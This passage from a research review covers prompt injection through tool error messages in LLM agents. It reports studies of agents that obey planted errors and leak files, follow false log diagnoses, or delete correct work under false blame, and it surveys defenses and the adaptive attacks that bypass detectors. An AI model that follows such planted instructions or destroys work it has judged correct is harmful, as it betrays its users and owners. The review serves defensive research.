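A good score for error messages would also have to include recovery from real failures. An agent that ignored every suggested next step would be safe from most of these attacks but would have failed Xu and Wu's missing-permission tests. In Patel and Pai's error trials, GPT-5.5 abandoned the original search 13% of the time and Qwen3-Coder did so 88% of the time. Patel and Pai did not test whether the agents that resisted false errors could still use real ones.

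### Authority may come from the place

A weaker version of the hypothesis fits more of the evidence. Agents may follow instructions wherever real instructions usually appear, and error messages are only one such place.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) studies attacks on agents in different kinds of work. In one example, a legal agent reads case notes to find out what the lawyers want. When an attacker planted a directive in those notes, the agent treated it like the partner's instructions it would normally find there. In finance, where the planted text was in web pages, attacks succeeded 18% of the time, a rate 3.6 times lower than in law. The legal and financial tasks also differed in other ways, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of location alone.

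An agent that has seen many helpful error messages has good reason to expect instructions in them. The false diagnoses in Pasquini and colleagues' server logs also appeared where an agent expected to find the cause of a fault.

This version predicts that the effect should vary with an agent's job and training, which is roughly what the results show. It doesn't require agents to reason about errors in a special way. It also implies that an attacker would gain nothing from using an error message where errors rarely contain instructions.

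### Agents that hear they are wrong

An error message is a sign that an agent's action has failed, and models may give too much weight to such signs, whatever their source. Ming, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge*, studied this with question answering instead of tools. One model answered a question, a second model acting as a judge criticized the answer, and the first could then revise it. The first model's instructions were to assess the criticism carefully and change its answer only for good reason.

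In the simplest case, the judge expressed doubt without giving a reason. GPT-4o's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, then fell from 96.5% to 76.0%, while the reasoning model o4-mini's accuracy fell only from 98% to 93%. When the judge invented studies and statistics to support its criticism, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 54.6% and o4-mini's only to 95.4%.

The most damaging judge quoted real web pages that supported a wrong answer. The accuracy of most of the stronger models fell by more than 50%, although o4-mini again did better. The test was hard because Ming and colleagues had selected questions for which three separate searches all found plausible evidence for a wrong answer. Still, it may be the closest to a tool error, because a tool can also cite facts that the model cannot check.

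Readiness to revise can also help. The judge's baseless doubts led GPT-4o to correct its answers to about 63% of the few ARC-Challenge questions it had got wrong. But it had far more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. Over several rounds of criticism, it often switched back and forth between a right and a wrong answer.

These experiments make it plausible that a report of failure can push a model to change its behavior. They don't show that it does so more than other text, because the judges gave only criticism, with no equally misleading neutral message for comparison. The experiments also tested only whether models would change an answer, a much smaller step than sending someone's files to a stranger.

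### Newer models under false blame

The models that Ming and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested a similar weakness in 14 newer models working as coding agents. Each agent began with verifiably correct work, some of it done earlier and some by the agent itself. It then received a false claim that this work had caused a problem. The evidence in its files supported the work, but the agent couldn't access the facts that would have settled the matter, so the right response was to leave the work unchanged and ask for more information.

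The agents damaged correct work in 12.5% of runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 19.7% with Claude Opus 5, 48.2% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.1% with MiniMax-M2.7. In one task, the head of infrastructure blamed a setting that gave a website its encrypted connection. GPT-5.6 Sol recognized that the site needed the setting and had no replacement for it, but deleted it anyway. Three other models with the same evidence kept the setting and asked for the certificate provider to check.

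This resembles GPT-5.5's tendency to flag a planted instruction and follow it anyway. Mao and colleagues found that strong models most often identified evidence supporting the existing work and then acted against it. Weaker models more often accepted the blame and made the change. The theory that errors simply stop models from being cautious would not explain the stronger models' behavior.

In these tests, accusations from someone in charge caused more damage than those that relied on urgency, supposed evidence or other kinds of pressure. When accusations were placed in the project's standing instructions and notes, the agent accepted the blame and made the destructive change in 39.7% of runs. Other sources of false blame included misleading signs in the agent's working environment, but the results don't isolate tool errors.

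The application running the model also mattered, but its effect varied by model. Grok 4.5 damaged work in 27.3% of runs in Claude Code and 43.1% in OpenCode, another coding application. MiniMax-M3 did better in the other applications than in Claude Code. GPT-5.6 Sol damaged work in 48% to 50% of runs in all four applications, including Codex. Codex's protections against Patel and Pai's messages may therefore depend on the type of attack, since a request to email data to a stranger looks much more suspicious than a request to undo some work.

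GPT-6 Astra followed genuine error messages literally, but this usually meant doing less, so we can't tell from this behavior whether it would send an email because an error message instructed it to.

### The comparison that would decide it

The evidence moderately supports the claim that agents obey error messages more than successful results. Two research groups found this pattern on average, using different models and messages, and GLM-5.1 is a fairly convincing individual case. There is hardly any evidence that a corrective way of reasoning explains this, because no experiment has ruled out the simpler explanation that agents do what seems necessary to finish. The claim that the effect is general looks false as it stands, given the results for GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder.

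An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the label on a reply independently of its usefulness. Half of the replies would label the call as a failure and half as a success. Within each half, some would include the result the agent needed and others would omit it. The planted instruction, the reason given for it and its place in the message would be the same in all four conditions.

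If agents complied more with replies labelled as failures even when those replies included the result, that would show that the label itself increases compliance. But an attacker could do just as well with a reply that was labelled a success but left out the result, if only the missing result mattered. Kosman's demonstrations hint that a formal label isn't essential, because their false errors worked without MCP's error flag.

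The researchers would also need to give each condition the same number of attempts at improvement and run every message many times. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 30% compliance rate from a 45% one takes about 160 independent trials of each. Repeating the experiment with and without a substitute tool would show whether an agent stops obeying errors once it has another way to finish the task. Adding genuine errors would show whether agents that resist malicious errors have also stopped using helpful ones.

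## Which recovery signals help without carrying an outsider's words?

It's still uncertain why agents obey some false errors, but they can't obey words they never see, so an application can keep outsiders' words away from its agent and report the failure in a safer form. Published designs range from a single pass/fail bit to a full error message with the risky parts replaced. The table applies five of them to the expired session in the ticket example.

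| Design | What the agent receives | What it can still repair | What an attacker can still influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail bit | Failed | Mistakes it can see in its own call, and faults that a retry clears | Whether the agent thinks the call failed |
| Code from a fixed list | `SESSION_EXPIRED` | Also failures with one obvious fix | Which listed failure the agent believes in |
| Typed fields | `SESSION_EXPIRED`, repair tool `ticket_login` | Also failures that need a particular tool, date or waiting time | The values, within their limits |
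| Message written from the code | "Your session has expired. Call ticket_login, then repeat create_ticket." | The same failures, with less to work out | The choice of message |
| Full message with tainted fields replaced | "create_ticket rejected Title#7: no authenticated session exists." | Most failures that don't depend on the replaced text | Which real errors occur, and any text the cleaning misses |

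These designs can all stop a legitimate tool from quoting a stranger's words, but a hostile tool can still give a false report of what happened under any of them.

### A bit, a code or a few fields

MCP's `isError` flag is already a pass/fail bit, so an application could forward the flag and discard the text. This is enough when the agent can find the mistake by rereading its own call, or when trying again works. It works less well for an expired session, where Xu and Wu's agents recovered more often when they were given the cause.

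An attacker can't hide an instruction in a single bit that reports success or failure, but a hostile tool can set that bit wrongly. If a payment tool takes the money and then reports a failure, the agent may pay again. An outsider who doesn't control the tool has less influence but may be able to cause a real failure, for example by submitting a title that is too long.

A code from a fixed list identifies the kind of failure. `SESSION_EXPIRED` gives the agent the same information as "no authenticated session exists" and should help about as much, although Xu and Wu tested only sentences. The developer has to write the list in advance, and any failure not on it needs a code such as `OTHER`, which is no more useful than a pass/fail bit.

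Typed fields add details that the application can check, such as a date, a number within set limits or the name of a tool the agent already has. These details made a big difference in earlier examples, where agents needed the current date to book a flight, the name of the login tool to restore a permission and the name of the call to repeat after a rate limit.

Naming a tool helps only if the right tool exists. In Xu and Wu's survey, 62 credential errors called for an action that an agent limited to MCP tools can't take. Only 12 came from servers that also offered a tool to fix the problem. For the other 50, a field telling the agent to ask its user for help would be most useful.

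### How a web standard separates codes from explanations

Web services have a standard format for errors that already makes much of this separation. Nottingham, Wilde and Dalal (2023), in *Problem Details for HTTP APIs*, define it in a document also known as RFC 9457. The format puts what a program needs and what a person needs in different fields. The ticket service could use it like this:

| Field | Purpose | Ticket example |
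|---|---|---|
| `type` | Identifies the kind of problem, in the form of a web address | The address for "session expired" |
| `status` | Repeats the response's status number | 401 |
| `title` | Summarizes the kind of problem for people, normally in the same words each time | "Your session has expired." |
| `detail` | Explains this particular failure to people | "create_ticket rejected the call: no authenticated session exists." |
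| `instance` | Identifies this particular failure | A reference for support staff |
| Extensions | Hold extra data for programs | `repair_tool`: `ticket_login` |

Programs must use `type` to identify the problem and shouldn't extract information from `detail`. The service should put any facts they need in extension fields. In an example from Nottingham and colleagues, a shop rejects a purchase with the `detail` text "Your current balance is 30, but that costs 50." and puts the number 30 in a separate `balance` field.

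The standard's stated reason for preferring extensions is that they are less error-prone, not that sentences are dangerous. But the same separation suits an agent, whose application can compare `type` with a list of known problems, check the extensions it recognizes, and drop `title` and `detail` before the model sees them. The standard already requires programs to ignore unfamiliar extensions and any field that holds the wrong type of value.

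In another of the standard's examples, a service rejects a form and returns a pointer to each faulty field. An application could check that each pointer leads to a field in the agent's own request. The agent would then know where to look without reading the service's explanation.

Programs also shouldn't open the `type` address automatically unless they are helping a developer. As a side effect, this rule keeps an agent away from a page that an attacker may have written.

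The format gives no protection if the application passes the whole object to the model, because `detail`, like any other error message, can contain text written by an outsider. The standard's security advice is mainly about errors that reveal too much information. That focus was reasonable for ordinary programs, which don't follow instructions in error text.

Cloudflare (2026) introduced structured errors for agents in February. An agent that requests one receives an error code and category, along with fields showing whether a retry may work, how long to wait and whether the website's owner has to act. Cloudflare intends agents to use these fields to decide when to retry and when to report the problem to someone else. Iannillo and colleagues' agents lacked this information and kept calling tools that could never work.

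One version of these errors also has two short sections explaining what happened and what to do. It is over 98% smaller than the equivalent web page, which saves tokens but isn't evidence that agents recover more often.

In April, Cloudflare extended the format to ten more errors, which it produces when it can't reach a website or understand its reply. Cloudflare still passes along the website's own errors unchanged, so an agent may receive free text from the site. A hostile site could also copy Cloudflare's fields, and the agent's application would need some way to tell who sent them.

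### Typed values between two models

Most tools that agents use return sentences, so something has to read the text and fill in the fields. If a language model does this, an attacker may be able to mislead it. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) limit the damage by dividing the work between two agents.

The quarantined agent reads the untrusted text but can't take actions. It can pass only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list the developer wrote to the privileged agent, which can take actions but never sees the text. The researchers enforce this with structured outputs, a feature that forces a model's reply into a set format. An attacker might take complete control of the quarantined agent and still be unable to send the privileged agent an instruction in words.

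Numbers need limits too, because computers store text as numbers and a long enough list of them could hold a sentence for the privileged agent to decode. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists for this reason. An application that accepts a waiting time from a tool should similarly set a maximum.

They tested the design on three kinds of agent, with attacks hidden in product reviews, emails and bug reports:

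| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping agent received two scores from 0 to 10 for each review, one for how strongly the review supported the product and one for how relevant it was. The calendar agent received a list of time slots. With these few values, both agents did as well as before.

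The bug-fixing agent received one of about 50 bug categories, an estimate of how extensive the repair would be, and the locations of suspicious code. Another agent, which had seen only these values, wrote three repair plans. A model that had read the bug report then chose one but could return only its number, so the system did not pass on any of the report's words.

Even so, the share of bugs repaired fell by 23 percentage points. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the loss of the reports' explanations, which often matter for a repair. They also found it hard to choose the right fields for this agent, which took considerable testing.

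None of the three agents received its untrusted text as a tool error, but the results suggest which errors would suit the design. An expired session resembles a calendar slot, because a code and a tool name describe it completely. A failed test in a large program is more like a bug report, because an agent that received only a few fields would probably lose useful detail.

### Guidance written in advance

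An application can turn a code back into a helpful sentence. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) did this in *QueryAgent* to improve accuracy rather than security. Their agent answered questions by searching a knowledge base (a large collection of linked facts), building each search one step at a time.

When a step failed, a component called ERASER identified the type of error and gave the agent a guideline that the researchers had written for that type, instead of the original error message. The guideline described the problem and suggested possible corrections. The researchers thought the original message would be harder for the model to interpret.

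ERASER used the database's response, messages from the programming language and a record of the agent's earlier steps. The record helped it distinguish between problems that looked the same, such as the different causes of an empty search result. If the agent had looked up the available relationships between facts and then used one that wasn't among them, ERASER could report that the agent had probably chosen the wrong relationship.

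The researchers compared these guidelines with the original error messages on two sets of questions. They scored the answers using F1, which is out of 100 here and falls when an answer includes wrong items or leaves out right ones.

| Feedback | GrailQA | GraphQ |
|---|---|---|
| Original error message | 43.7 | 35.3 |
| Prepared guideline | 60.5 | 50.8 |

These are large gains, but the experiments used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now very old. When a session expired, Xu and Wu's newer agents hardly needed to be told the next step once they knew the cause. ERASER also recognized problems, such as some empty results, that the original feedback explained poorly or not at all, so part of its advantage may come from better detection rather than better wording.

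The guidelines also often failed to correct the answer. Huang and colleagues checked 200 questions by hand and found that the agent had received a guideline on 43% of them and fully corrected its work on 30% of those.

A fixed sentence gives an attacker no more influence than the error code that selects it. In the ticket example, the application could take both tool names from its own records and respond to `SESSION_EXPIRED` with "Your session has expired. Call ticket_login, then repeat create_ticket."

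This works best when a few types cover most failures. A developer who connects an agent to dozens of servers can't write guidance for every error those servers might return, and would need a vague sentence for the rest. ERASER also depends on detailed feedback to identify the error, so if a service returns only "failed", the application may be unable to choose the right sentence.

### Replacing outsiders' words in logs

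An agent that investigates faults in a large computer system may need most of the original message. Pasquini and colleagues designed AIOpsShield for this case. It keeps the parts of a log entry that the company's software wrote and replaces the parts an outsider could have written.

The method depends on logs being repetitive. A program may record thousands of failed logins, usually in the same sentence with a different name and time. If the defender knows where the name goes, software can replace it without judging whether it contains an attack.

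AIOpsShield finds these places before the agent goes into use. It first explores the application to list the pages and functions that accept input, and the defender can add any it missed. It then sends faulty requests containing a unique marker word, using the same software as the researchers' attack tool, AIOpsDoom. Next, it searches all the logs, measurements and traces for the marker, including encoded or otherwise disguised forms, because an outsider's words could appear wherever the marker does.

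For each of these entries, AIOpsShield creates a template that separates the fixed wording from the parts that vary. Suppose SocialNet, the test social network, records that the user "CANARY" (the marker) is not registered. The template keeps the sentence but labels the name as an untrusted username. For data that already has named fields, software can derive the template directly. For ordinary sentences, a language model writes a regular expression, a pattern that a program can match against text.

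A pattern that fits the marker might fail on more unusual input from an attacker. AIOpsShield therefore replaces the marker with five random strings drawn from all printable characters and asks the model for one pattern that matches all five resulting entries. It tests the pattern and sends any failure back to the model to correct. The researchers still recommend that a person check the results. An attacker can't influence this stage, because the data contains no input from outside users.

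When the agent later requests a log, AIOpsShield compares each entry with the templates and replaces untrusted parts with labels such as `User#12`. The same name always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one user caused several errors. Human engineers can still read the original log.

Setting up AIOpsShield produced 84 templates for SocialNet, 12 for HotelReservation and 132 for AstronomyShop. The researchers then repeated their attacks, which had succeeded in 90% of trials without protection. None succeeded this time, because AIOpsShield replaced every planted text before the agent saw it.

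To test whether the labels made the agent less useful, the researchers ran the Flash agent with GPT-4.1 three times on each of 12 tasks based on real faults, with no attack. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 with it. This is encouraging, but the agent failed five of the tasks every time under both conditions, so those tasks couldn't reveal any harm. The faults came from incorrect port settings and a missing database user, which an engineer can diagnose without reading what visitors typed. A fault that occurs only when a name contains an unusual character would be a harder test, because AIOpsShield would hide the evidence.

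AIOpsShield has several other gaps. It can miss an input during setup, and entries that match no template reach the agent unchanged. Some messages may have too little structure for a template. A software update could also add new messages, which would require the defender to repeat the setup. AIOpsShield also doesn't help if an attacker controls one of the agent's tools, because that tool can return text that never appeared during setup.

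The same method could replace a ticket title with `Title#7` in the ticket service's errors. This would be worthwhile even if the agent had copied the title from a customer's email and so had already read the words, because they would no longer appear in a message from a tool the agent has reason to trust.

### How much a signal can hold

A signal that can take N values has a capacity of log<sub>2</sub> N bits, which roughly measures how much an attacker could communicate through it. A signal that combines one of 7 failure types with one of 12 tool names has 7 × 12 = 84 possible values, or about 6.4 bits. In free text, each character can be any of 95 printable characters, or about 6.57 bits, so 200 characters can hold about 1,300 bits.

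| Signal | Possible messages | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 |
| One of 7 failure types | 7 | 2.8 |
| A failure type and one of 12 tools | 84 | 6.4 |
| The same, plus a wait of 1 to 60 seconds | 5,040 | 12.3 |
| 100 printable characters | 95<sup>100</sup> | 657 |
| 200 printable characters | 95<sup>200</sup> | 1,314 |

An attacker limited to the 84 messages would need more than 200 errors to send as much information as one 200-character text can hold. The agent would also have to decode them, which it has no reason to do.

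*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested how the length of a message affects its usefulness and risk. An Explore Agent reads untrusted text and sends short hints to a Safe Agent, which takes the actions. The Explore Agent can see what the Safe Agent has done, so it only needs to supply what is missing for the next step. For the expired session, the hint could be "Session expired. Call ticket_login, then retry create_ticket.", which is 61 characters long.

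The hints are free text, usually limited to 100 characters. A separate model checks each one for signs of an attack, and the Safe Agent's instructions label hints as untrusted. The design relies on it being hard to write an attack that fits the limit, gets past the checker and persuades a strong model.

With GPT-5.2, the agent repaired 62.5% of bugs, compared with 61.2% for an undefended agent, and attack success fell from 97% to zero. An agent that received nothing from the bug report repaired no bugs. Jacob and colleagues' typed fields reduced their bug-fixing agent's performance much more, on the same model and an overlapping set of bugs. A short sentence therefore seems to preserve information that the fields lose. On AgentDojo, the hints barely changed overall usefulness, but the agent completed only 66.7% of workplace chat tasks, down from 90.5%.

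The researchers then designed an attack specifically for this system, optimizing malicious hints and making the Explore Agent copy them word for word every time. In 57 of 232 tasks, at least one malicious hint got past the checker. The Safe Agent carried out the attacker's action in 11 tasks (4.7%). The attack never succeeded when the researchers reran those 11 tasks five times each, so chance seems to have played a large part.

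As Hu and colleagues raised the limit from 50 to 200 characters, the agent repaired more bugs, but the attacks also succeeded more often. This supports using capacity as a rough guide to risk, although they measured repairs on only 20 bugs. They don't claim any formal guarantee, and at limits of 50 and 100 characters their system cost about twice as much to run as an ordinary agent.

Both bug-fixing experiments treated only the bug report as untrusted. The acting agents still read the full output of the commands they ran, including errors. A customer's words in a failing test, as in Mikhalev's example, would have reached the agents despite these defenses.

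### Why a small signal can still cause harm

Capacity measures how many different messages a signal can express, not how much damage each one can do. A single bit would be dangerous if the agent deleted a database whenever it received a 1, so a developer has to consider what the agent will do after each possible message.

A hostile server can return a false error code. If it reports an expired session, the agent may log in again and send its password to whichever login tool the application associates with that code. The application should therefore prevent one server's error from causing the agent to use another server's credentials.

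A server can also keep reporting a temporary failure, so that the agent retries until it runs out of time or money. The application can prevent this by limiting the number of retries itself instead of relying on the model to stop. Before it repeats a payment or an order, it should also check whether the earlier call succeeded.

Some actions on the list may be harmful in themselves. One of the wrong steps in Xu and Wu's experiment was to close the ticket the agent was trying to create. A message recommending that step fits in the same 6.4 bits as the correct advice to log in. A safer application would assign one tool to each failure type in advance, so that `SESSION_EXPIRED` could lead only to `ticket_login`. The server would then choose among 7 messages instead of 84, and none could include `close_ticket`.

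Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent deception. Someone could write a false bug report that directs the agent to the wrong file, or a false review that results in a low score for a good product. The shopping agent takes the median of all the scores, so one false review has little effect when there are many honest ones. An error message usually has only one source, so the application can't use a median to limit the effect of a false one.

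### Deleting the advice and checking the source

Xu and Wu tested their filter, which deletes the next step from an error message, only on honest messages. It may be a simpler defense, but an attacker would write messages to get around it.

The filter is a language model that reads the untrusted text, so an attacker can try to mislead it too. Because the filter returns free text, a successful attack can make it pass on the attacker's words, whereas a quarantined agent limited to typed fields can pass on only a wrong value.

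An attacker may not need to give the agent a separate next step. Kosman's false calculator error listed a private file as a requirement of the calculation, so the demand was part of the supposed cause. If a filter had deleted the recommended repair from Pasquini and colleagues' logs but kept the false diagnosis, the diagnosis could still have led the agent to make its system less secure.

The filter also removes help that agents need. Xu and Wu's agents rarely recovered from a missing permission or a rate limit when they saw only the cause, which is all the filter leaves. It might be better for the filtering model to choose a code and for the application to supply the next step from its own list. Jacob and colleagues' results suggest that this could work for common failures, but they didn't test it on tool errors.

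In *VATS*, Patel and Pai similarly advise developers to keep error codes apart from "help text" so that the model doesn't confuse facts with instructions. This separation helps when the application uses the code and either withholds the help text or treats it as untrusted, but putting the two in different fields isn't enough if the model reads both.

They also advise checking that an error came from the system before the agent trusts it. This would help against a website that imitates Cloudflare's errors, or a customer's note made to look like a message from the testing program. It wouldn't have stopped the attack in their experiment, where the false errors did come from the search tool.

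Their other two suggestions are to flag words such as "run", "send" and "delete" in error messages, and to ask the user before following any instruction in an error. They didn't measure how much any of the four changes would help. A word list would miss an instruction phrased as a requirement, and one long enough to catch most instructions would probably also flag "Call ticket_login first." Asking the user is more reliable if the user can tell a safe request from a harmful one, but it interrupts them for simple repairs the agent could have made alone.

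## What protects an agent that must read raw error text?

A single code can describe an expired session, but for some failures the agent needs the original message. Compiler errors can combine types, names and line numbers in more ways than a developer could list in advance. A stack trace shows the chain of function calls that led to a crash, and the useful line may be anywhere in it. An agent using an unfamiliar service has no list of that service's errors, and an incident log may hold the only evidence of an unusual fault.

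*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes what an agent loses when it can't read such text. In one example, an agent answers questions by querying a database, and ordinary code analyses the results so that the model never reads them. This keeps text planted in the database from reaching the model, but the model also can't tell whether the results answer the question or whether it needs another query.

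If an agent reads raw error text, its developer has to limit what the text can make it do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action that could harm the system or its surroundings. A developer can enforce this by giving the text to a model that can't act, by tracking which data outsiders may have written, or by checking each action before it runs. Training and detectors can make an agent less likely to follow planted instructions but can't guarantee that it won't.

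### Giving the text to a model that can't act

Jacob and colleagues' typed fields are a strict version of a design that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In that design, a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text on behalf of a privileged model that takes actions.

The privileged model can also pass text along without reading it. Ordinary software stores the text under a name such as `ERROR_1`, the model uses that name in its tool calls, and the software inserts the text only when a call runs. An agent could attach a full stack trace to a bug report this way. Whoever opens the report, possibly another agent, would still read any text an outsider had put in the trace.

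A coding agent usually has to understand the text as well as forward it. In the safest design Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest for such an agent, the quarantined model converts outside code and documentation into a formal description with strict limits, for instance on the length of each name. The coding agent sees no plain-language explanations or examples. The researchers expect this to make the agent less useful but didn't measure by how much. The losses of Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing agent suggest that the drop could be large.

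Another design makes the agent list its tool calls before it reads any results. A planted instruction then can't add a call, although it may change the contents of a planned one, such as the text of an email. The design suits predictable tasks but can prevent recovery from errors. An agent that planned only to call `create_ticket` can't call `ticket_login` when it discovers that the session has expired.

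### Tracking which data outsiders may have written

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and uses them to decide which actions to allow. Costa, Köpf and colleagues built one such system, FIDES, at Microsoft (*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). In FIDES, one label records whether the data is trusted, and another records who may read it.

When the agent combines data, the result gets the stricter label, so anything based partly on untrusted text is untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. Before each tool call, ordinary software compares the labels with a policy. The policy can block a payment that untrusted text may have influenced, or an email to someone who isn't allowed to read its contents.

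A basic agent with labels quickly becomes hard to use, because once it reads one untrusted email, everything the model writes afterwards is treated as untrusted, and the agent may be unable to send any messages for the rest of the task. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted fields under names and showing the model only the trusted fields. The model can query a quarantined model about the hidden text and restrict the answer to a fixed type. A developer might let a yes-or-no answer influence a sensitive action because it carries only one bit, but might not let a free-text answer do so.

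For a failed ticket, the agent could ask whether the session has expired and log in if the answer is yes. It could also read the whole error, but would then lose permission for sensitive actions. That tradeoff may be reasonable for a compiler error if the agent only needs to edit files in an isolated copy of the project.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the average results for ordinary tasks across four kinds of work, and shows how many planted instructions succeeded in separate tests with attacks.

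| Agent | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policy checks | 84% | 152 |
| Basic agent with policy checks | 42% | 0 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 61% | 21 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 50% | 0 |

The policy checks stopped every attack, but FIDES completed far fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. A stronger model, o1, used the hidden variables better, which widened FIDES's lead from 8 to 16 percentage points over the basic agent with policy checks.

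The zeros depend on correct labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so none of those attacks could arrive through a field that FIDES trusted. A developer doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. If a tool passes on a remote service's error as one string, the safe choice is to label the whole string untrusted, including the useful parts. Even with correct labels, an attacker may be able to distort a summary without triggering a forbidden action.

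Several of the failures were banking tasks in which the agent had to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file made the conversation untrusted, so the policy blocked the payment that the user wanted. The policy can block error recovery in the same way when a genuine error message names a next step.

### Checking the action before it runs

A permission check can ignore the error text and examine only what the agent is about to do. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model for this. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, the proposed tool call, and a list of earlier calls with a short status or summary for each, but never the raw text that the agent has read.

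The checker tests whether this kind of assistant should use the tool at all, whether the call serves the user's request, and whether the call's details match what the user wanted. If the user asked for an email to a colleague, for example, the last test should catch a changed recipient.

On AgentDojo, the most effective of seven standard attacks succeeded 45.1% of the time against an undefended GPT-4o agent and 0.7% of the time against the protected agent. The agent completed 85% of ordinary tasks with or without the checker. With the checker, tasks took about 1.4 times as long when there was no attack and 1.7 times as long when there was one. *AgentVisor* reports headline figures of a 0.65% attack success rate and an average loss of 1.45 percentage points on ordinary tasks, but these figures also cover attacks in the user's own request.

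Most of these attacks used fixed, handwritten wording, so a determined attacker might succeed more often. The summaries are one possible weakness, because a summary of a tool's result could repeat an outsider's words. AgentVisor also gives the agent one chance to revise a rejected call and then runs the revised call without checking it.

A person can approve the actions that software can't judge. According to Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, this works fairly well for an email assistant on a computer, because the user is already there and expects a particular message. It is harder through a voice interface and impractical for a coding agent that runs many commands. Tired users may approve unsafe actions, and even careful users can miss hidden changes. For instance, a hijacked coding agent might add a reference to a harmful package without asking to install it, leaving the user to install it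 when the program fails to compile.

Applications should therefore save these questions for actions that recovering from a failed call doesn't normally require. Developers could approve logging in again to the same service in advance. An error that leads the agent to a new recipient, an unfamiliar source of software or a private file is a much better reason to interrupt the user.

### Training and detectors

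Developers can also train a model to follow only its user's instructions, or use a detector to remove suspicious text before the model reads it. Both are easy to add to an existing agent and did well in early tests. But those tests mostly used fixed sets of attacks, while a real attacker can keep changing the text until the attack works.

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) designed attacks tailored to eight defenses and got past each one more than half the time. The share of attacks that one detector flagged fell from 61% to between 1% and 10%. The agents used small models that are now very old, and the attackers had full access to the models and the defenses.

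*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with stronger models and 12 published defenses, some of which protect against malicious users instead of planted text. Most of the defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks raised most of those rates above 90%. Against Meta SecAlign, a model that its developers trained to resist injections, the rate on AgentDojo rose from 2% to 96%. Three detectors failed against more than 90% of the attacks and a fourth, PIGuard, against 71%. In a separate competition, human attackers succeeded against every defense they faced.

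These attackers could try many times, and in the detector tests they saw the detector's score after each attempt. Someone who plants text in a company's log usually gets much less feedback, though they could practice on a public detector. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, but not enough on their own.

One attack technique that worked was to present the harmful action as a requirement for completing the user's task, as the false errors did in the experiments by Kosman and by Patel and Pai. Reminding the agent of its task doesn't help much against this technique, because the agent treats the harmful action as part of the task.

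### Testing what an action depends on

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) tests whether a proposed action depends on suspicious text. After a tool returns a result, AgentSentry runs the model's next step several times without carrying out any action. In one run, it replaces the user's request with a question about whether the tool's text is meant to control the agent, and asks the model to quote any such passages exactly. It then deletes those passages and repeats the step with the original request. If the model no longer proposes the action, the deleted text probably caused it, so the agent continues with the cleaned version.

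The researchers tested AgentSentry on AgentDojo, running 949 attacks against each of three models. None succeeded, so the success rate of such attacks is probably below about 0.4% for each model. On average, the agents completed 76.1% of user tasks while under attack. AgentSentry intervened unnecessarily in 2% to 5% of ordinary tasks and raised their average time from 17 to 38 seconds.

AgentSentry did less well on attacks that took longer to develop, such as those that first entered the agent's memory. Of 96 such attacks, 11 succeeded. Of 36 attacks the researchers designed against AgentSentry itself, 19 worked on an undefended agent and 2 still worked with the defense. Those 2 supplied a false recipient as ordinary data, so they contained no instruction to remove. A false diagnosis in a log could get past the defense in the same way.

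### When an honest error looks like an attack

Recovery is harder to protect because genuine errors also contain instructions. An error may tell the agent to call `ticket_login` when the user asked only for a support ticket, so a rule against following any instruction in a tool result would block the repair. AgentVisor's checker doesn't read the error, so it needs an accurate status for the failed call to decide whether logging in serves the request. With AgentSentry, deleting the sentence that recommends the login might stop the agent from logging in, just as deleting an attacker's instruction would stop the attacker's action. AgentSentry is supposed to leave ordinary procedures alone, but its paper acknowledges that it can remove steps a legitimate task needs.

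AgentDojo is a poor test of this because its tasks contain few helpful instructions from outsiders. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. They therefore wrote 60 longer tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, each requiring the agent to follow at least one helpful instruction it finds along the way. Several of these instructions come from failed or interrupted actions. For instance, a bank asks for a one-time password before a large payment, and GitHub reports a conflict and suggests fetching the latest changes first.

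They then made 560 attack cases by combining the tasks with planted instructions. The table shows results for GPT-4o, except in the last row, where the model is Meta SecAlign.

| Defense | How it works | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
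| Spotlighting | Marks tool results as untrusted | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 | Detector | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI | Detector | 0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
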